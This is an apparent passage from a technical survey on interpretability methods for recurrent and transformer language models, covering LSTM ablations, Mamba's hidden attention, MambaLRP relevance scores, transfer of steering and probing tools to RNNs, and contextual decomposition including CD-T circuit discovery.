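Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, suspected that this sum accounts for most of an ordinary LSTM's performance. They retrained language models with parts of the LSTM removed, using training settings that others had tuned for the full version. The table shows perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard test for language models, at two model sizes.

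| Model | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Candidate sees only the current input | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| Same, without the output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Candidate and gates see only the current input | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| No gates (simple recurrent network) | 140.9 | 126.1 |

Removing the feedback into the candidate slightly improved perplexity, whereas removing the gates made it much worse. The fourth model's cell state is exactly the kind of sum derived above. This model matched the full LSTM's perplexity at medium size and was about 4 points worse at large size.

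These are retrained models, so the results do not show that a standard LSTM does not use its feedback. In the English network, syntax unit 1150 controls the gates of number units 776 and 988 in its own layer. Units in the fourth model could not control gates in their own layer, so the gates would have to get such information from the layer below. Perplexity averages over all words, so it could hide worse performance on long-distance agreement.

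Levy and colleagues call the LSTM's memory cell a "cousin" of attention, since both compute weighted sums, and describe three differences. For each word, an LSTM has a separate weight for every unit, while an attention head has a single weight. The LSTM's weight for a given word can only fall as the text goes on, which favours recent words. Attention weights add up to 1, whereas the LSTM's can add up to as much as the number of words.

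### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba applies a linear recurrence to each channel, one coordinate of a layer's input, and gives each channel a small state of its own:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The layer computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from its input at step $t$. Since $\bar{A}_t$ is diagonal, each number in the state decays separately. The later Mamba-2 uses an input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes.

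Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence and found that the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x_j$, with weights

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_j$$

Together, these weights form a matrix like the one an attention head computes, so methods that explain transformers through their attention weights can use it. However, there are far more of these matrices than there are attention heads in a transformer. A small vision model with 384 channels has 384 per layer, while the comparable transformer has three heads. Each matrix is also a sum over the numbers in its channel's state.

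Ali and colleagues get one score per input by averaging the matrices over all channels and multiplying the results across layers. A second version also uses gradients to make the scores specific to a particular class. Averaging is crude because a positive weight in one channel can cancel a negative weight in another, even if the two channels affect the prediction differently.

Most of the tests used images. The researchers blacked out the highest-scoring parts first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The gradient version scored 16.6 on Mamba, and its counterpart scored 15.4 on a transformer. When they removed the lowest-scoring parts first, where higher is better, the scores were 39.6 on Mamba and 48.1 on the transformer. The researchers point out that these comparisons do not show which model is easier to explain. On film reviews, the method did about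 as well on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model as its counterpart did on the transformer BERT.

The recurrence is only part of a Mamba layer. Before it, a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, and after it, the layer multiplies the result by a gate computed from the same input. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write these steps as matrices too:

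$$y = W \alpha Z M x$$

Here $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ the activation function after it and $W$ the gate. The matrices $W$ and $Z$ are diagonal, and their entries come from the actual input. The blackout score improved from 16.6 to 11.4. In another test, the researchers measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object in the picture:

| Parts included | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Recurrence only | 53.2% |
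| All except the convolution | 50.6% |
| All except the gate | 55.8% |
| All | 62.5% |

Adding the gate without the convolution gave worse results than the recurrence alone, so a more complete formula does not always give better scores. On language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the full version improved results by at least 2.2% when words were added back in order of relevance, and by more than 10% when they were removed. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrices for RWKV and Griffin, another recurrent design. In all of these, a token that acts only by changing a gate still gets no share, as in the counter.

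### Relevance scores for Mamba

*MambaLRP* computes the same shares within the recurrence by holding $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ constant and taking gradient times input. With these factors fixed, the recurrence is linear, so gradient times input gives exactly the terms of the sum.

The gate after the recurrence needs its own rule. Both of its factors depend on the input, and gradient times input counts such a product twice. For example, the slope of $y = x^2$ is $2x$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives $2y$. The method therefore halves the relevance at the gate. Giving all of it to one of the two factors did worse in the researchers' tests. A third rule handles Mamba's activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, by treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.

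The scores were tested on classifiers fine-tuned from Mamba. The words of film reviews were altered one after another, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and the area between the two curves of the predicted class's logit was measured. A larger area is better. The table shows the results for the model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 1.157 |
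| LRP without the new rules | 0.820 |
| Hidden attention, multiplied across layers | 0.452 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.341 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 |
| Gradient times input | -0.043 |

On the smallest model, the full method scored 1.978. The score fell to 0.577 without the rule for the recurrence, but only to 1.721 without the rule for the gate. As in LSTMs, then, what matters most is the choice of what to hold constant inside the recurrence. But film reviews mostly test content, so a method that ignores gates can do well on them and still miss a word that erases the state.

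*MambaLRP* also examined Mamba-130M as a language model, on 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. For each of ten generated tokens, most of the relevance fell on the last few tokens, but some relevant tokens appeared throughout the context. When the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, the scores highlighted earlier dates in the text.

### Do transformer tools work on recurrent models?

These models can also be studied with methods other than decomposition. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. Their most closely matched comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

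The first method, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. The added vector is the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, although the researchers had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they compress the past into one state. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked. Doing both at once had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of the two, perhaps because a change in the residual stream already reaches the state.

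The second method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer that turns that layer's output into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

For the third, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly if it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could recover the right answer on hard Bob questions. Logistic regression probes reached an AUC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. Using the probes' outputs to detect Bob prompts worked slightly less well in Mamba (0.79) than in BTLM (0.84).

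All three methods therefore carry over fairly well. This is not very surprising, because they mostly work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV have just as transformers do. The shared English LSTM has no such stream, so we can infer little about it from these results. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace a computation through individual components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

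### Contextual decomposition for convolutional networks

Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, also extended CD to convolutional networks that predict a word's grammatical features from its letters. A convolution is linear, so its output splits exactly into inside and outside parts, and the averaging rule for tanh also works for these networks' activation function. Max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's highest value in the word, requires a new step. The method finds the position of that value and passes on the inside and outside parts from there. Letters get no credit for determining which position is selected, just as inputs get no credit for setting a gate that is taken as given.

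To check contextual decomposition (CD), the researchers added an artificial character to Spanish words. When the character appeared in every singular word and no plural word, the network predicted singular with 100% accuracy, and CD always gave it the highest score. When the character appeared equally often in both, its score no longer stood out. In the real word "económicas", CD identified the "a" as marking feminine and the "s" as marking plural.

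### Contextual decomposition for transformers

In a transformer, an attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, one for each visible position, multiplied by the attention weights. If one takes the weights as given, this sum splits exactly, just like a linear recurrence. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, divide the weights as well. Their method, CD-T, handles a head as follows:

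1. It splits the queries, keys and values into inside and outside parts. Each intercept is divided in proportion to the size of the two parts, as Singh and colleagues had proposed.
2. It multiplies the inside queries by the inside keys to get inside attention scores.
3. It applies a softmax to these scores, which gives inside attention weights.
4. It multiplies the inside weights by the inside values. The result is the inside part of the output, and everything else is outside.

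The third step can make CD-T undercount what a head carries from the focus words. Suppose the focus is "boys" in "the boys near the car", and a first-layer head at "car" attends to "boys" with a weight of 0.9. The query at "car" has no inside part, so all inside scores are 0, and a softmax over five zeros gives every word a weight of 0.2. If the value at "boys" is 1, the head carries 0.9 from "boys" to "car", but CD-T counts only 0.2 of that as inside. With twenty visible words, it would count 0.05. The original LSTM rule has a similar effect when later words hold a forget gate open. Treating the attention weights as fixed would avoid the undercounting, but would ignore the contribution of the words that determine where the head attends.

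Transformers also normalise the residual stream before most steps, dividing it by a measure of its size. The CD-T paper gives no rule for this. The simplest choice is to treat the divisor as a constant and divide both parts by it, much as Wolf and colleagues do for Mamba-2. The two parts still add up to the normalised stream, but each part also affects the divisor, and the decomposition ignores this effect.

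Hsu and colleagues mostly use CD-T to study attention heads instead of words. For a given head, the inside part is the difference between its actual output and its average output on altered texts. CD-T passes this difference forward and measures its size relative to the outside part in each component it reaches. The algorithm first picks the heads with the largest effect on the model's output, then the heads that most affect those, and so on. The result is a circuit, a small set of components that should reproduce the behaviour by itself.

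The researchers compared these circuits with ones others had found by hand for three tasks: the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, choosing a later year in sentences about how long something lasted, and completing the documentation of a Python function. CD-T recovered the hand-made circuits with an average AUC of 97%. It took seconds, while ACDC, which tests connections by replacing activations, often took hours. EAP, a faster approximation of ACDC, was about as quick as CD-T but slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

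CD-T was especially good at finding backup heads in the "Mary and John" task. Given Gong and colleagues' proof about dormant backups, those it found probably already had some effect in the intact model.

Agreement with a hand-made circuit is an imperfect standard, so the researchers also removed all heads outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. CD-T matched the full model with fewer heads than EAP on every task, though the hand-made circuits did better than both at the same size. Average scores can overstate how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. On the Python task, one CD-T circuit scored 3.235 against the full model's 3.661, but it chose the right variable name in only 57% of the cases that the full model got right, compared with 66% for the best hand-made circuit.

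The circuits contain only attention heads, with all MLPs left in place, and the relevance measure ignores whether a head helps or hurts. CD-T also has a numerical safeguard that changes the shares. When the inside and outside parts of a value have opposite signs, it may set one to 0 and give the total to the other, to stop both from growing out of control over many layers. In the LSTM example where a closed gate leaves 0.585 inside and -0.585 outside, this would sensibly set both to 0. But when the inside part is 0.737 and the outside part is -0.237, it would record 0.5 for one and 0 for the other, losing the evidence that the two parts had opposite signs.
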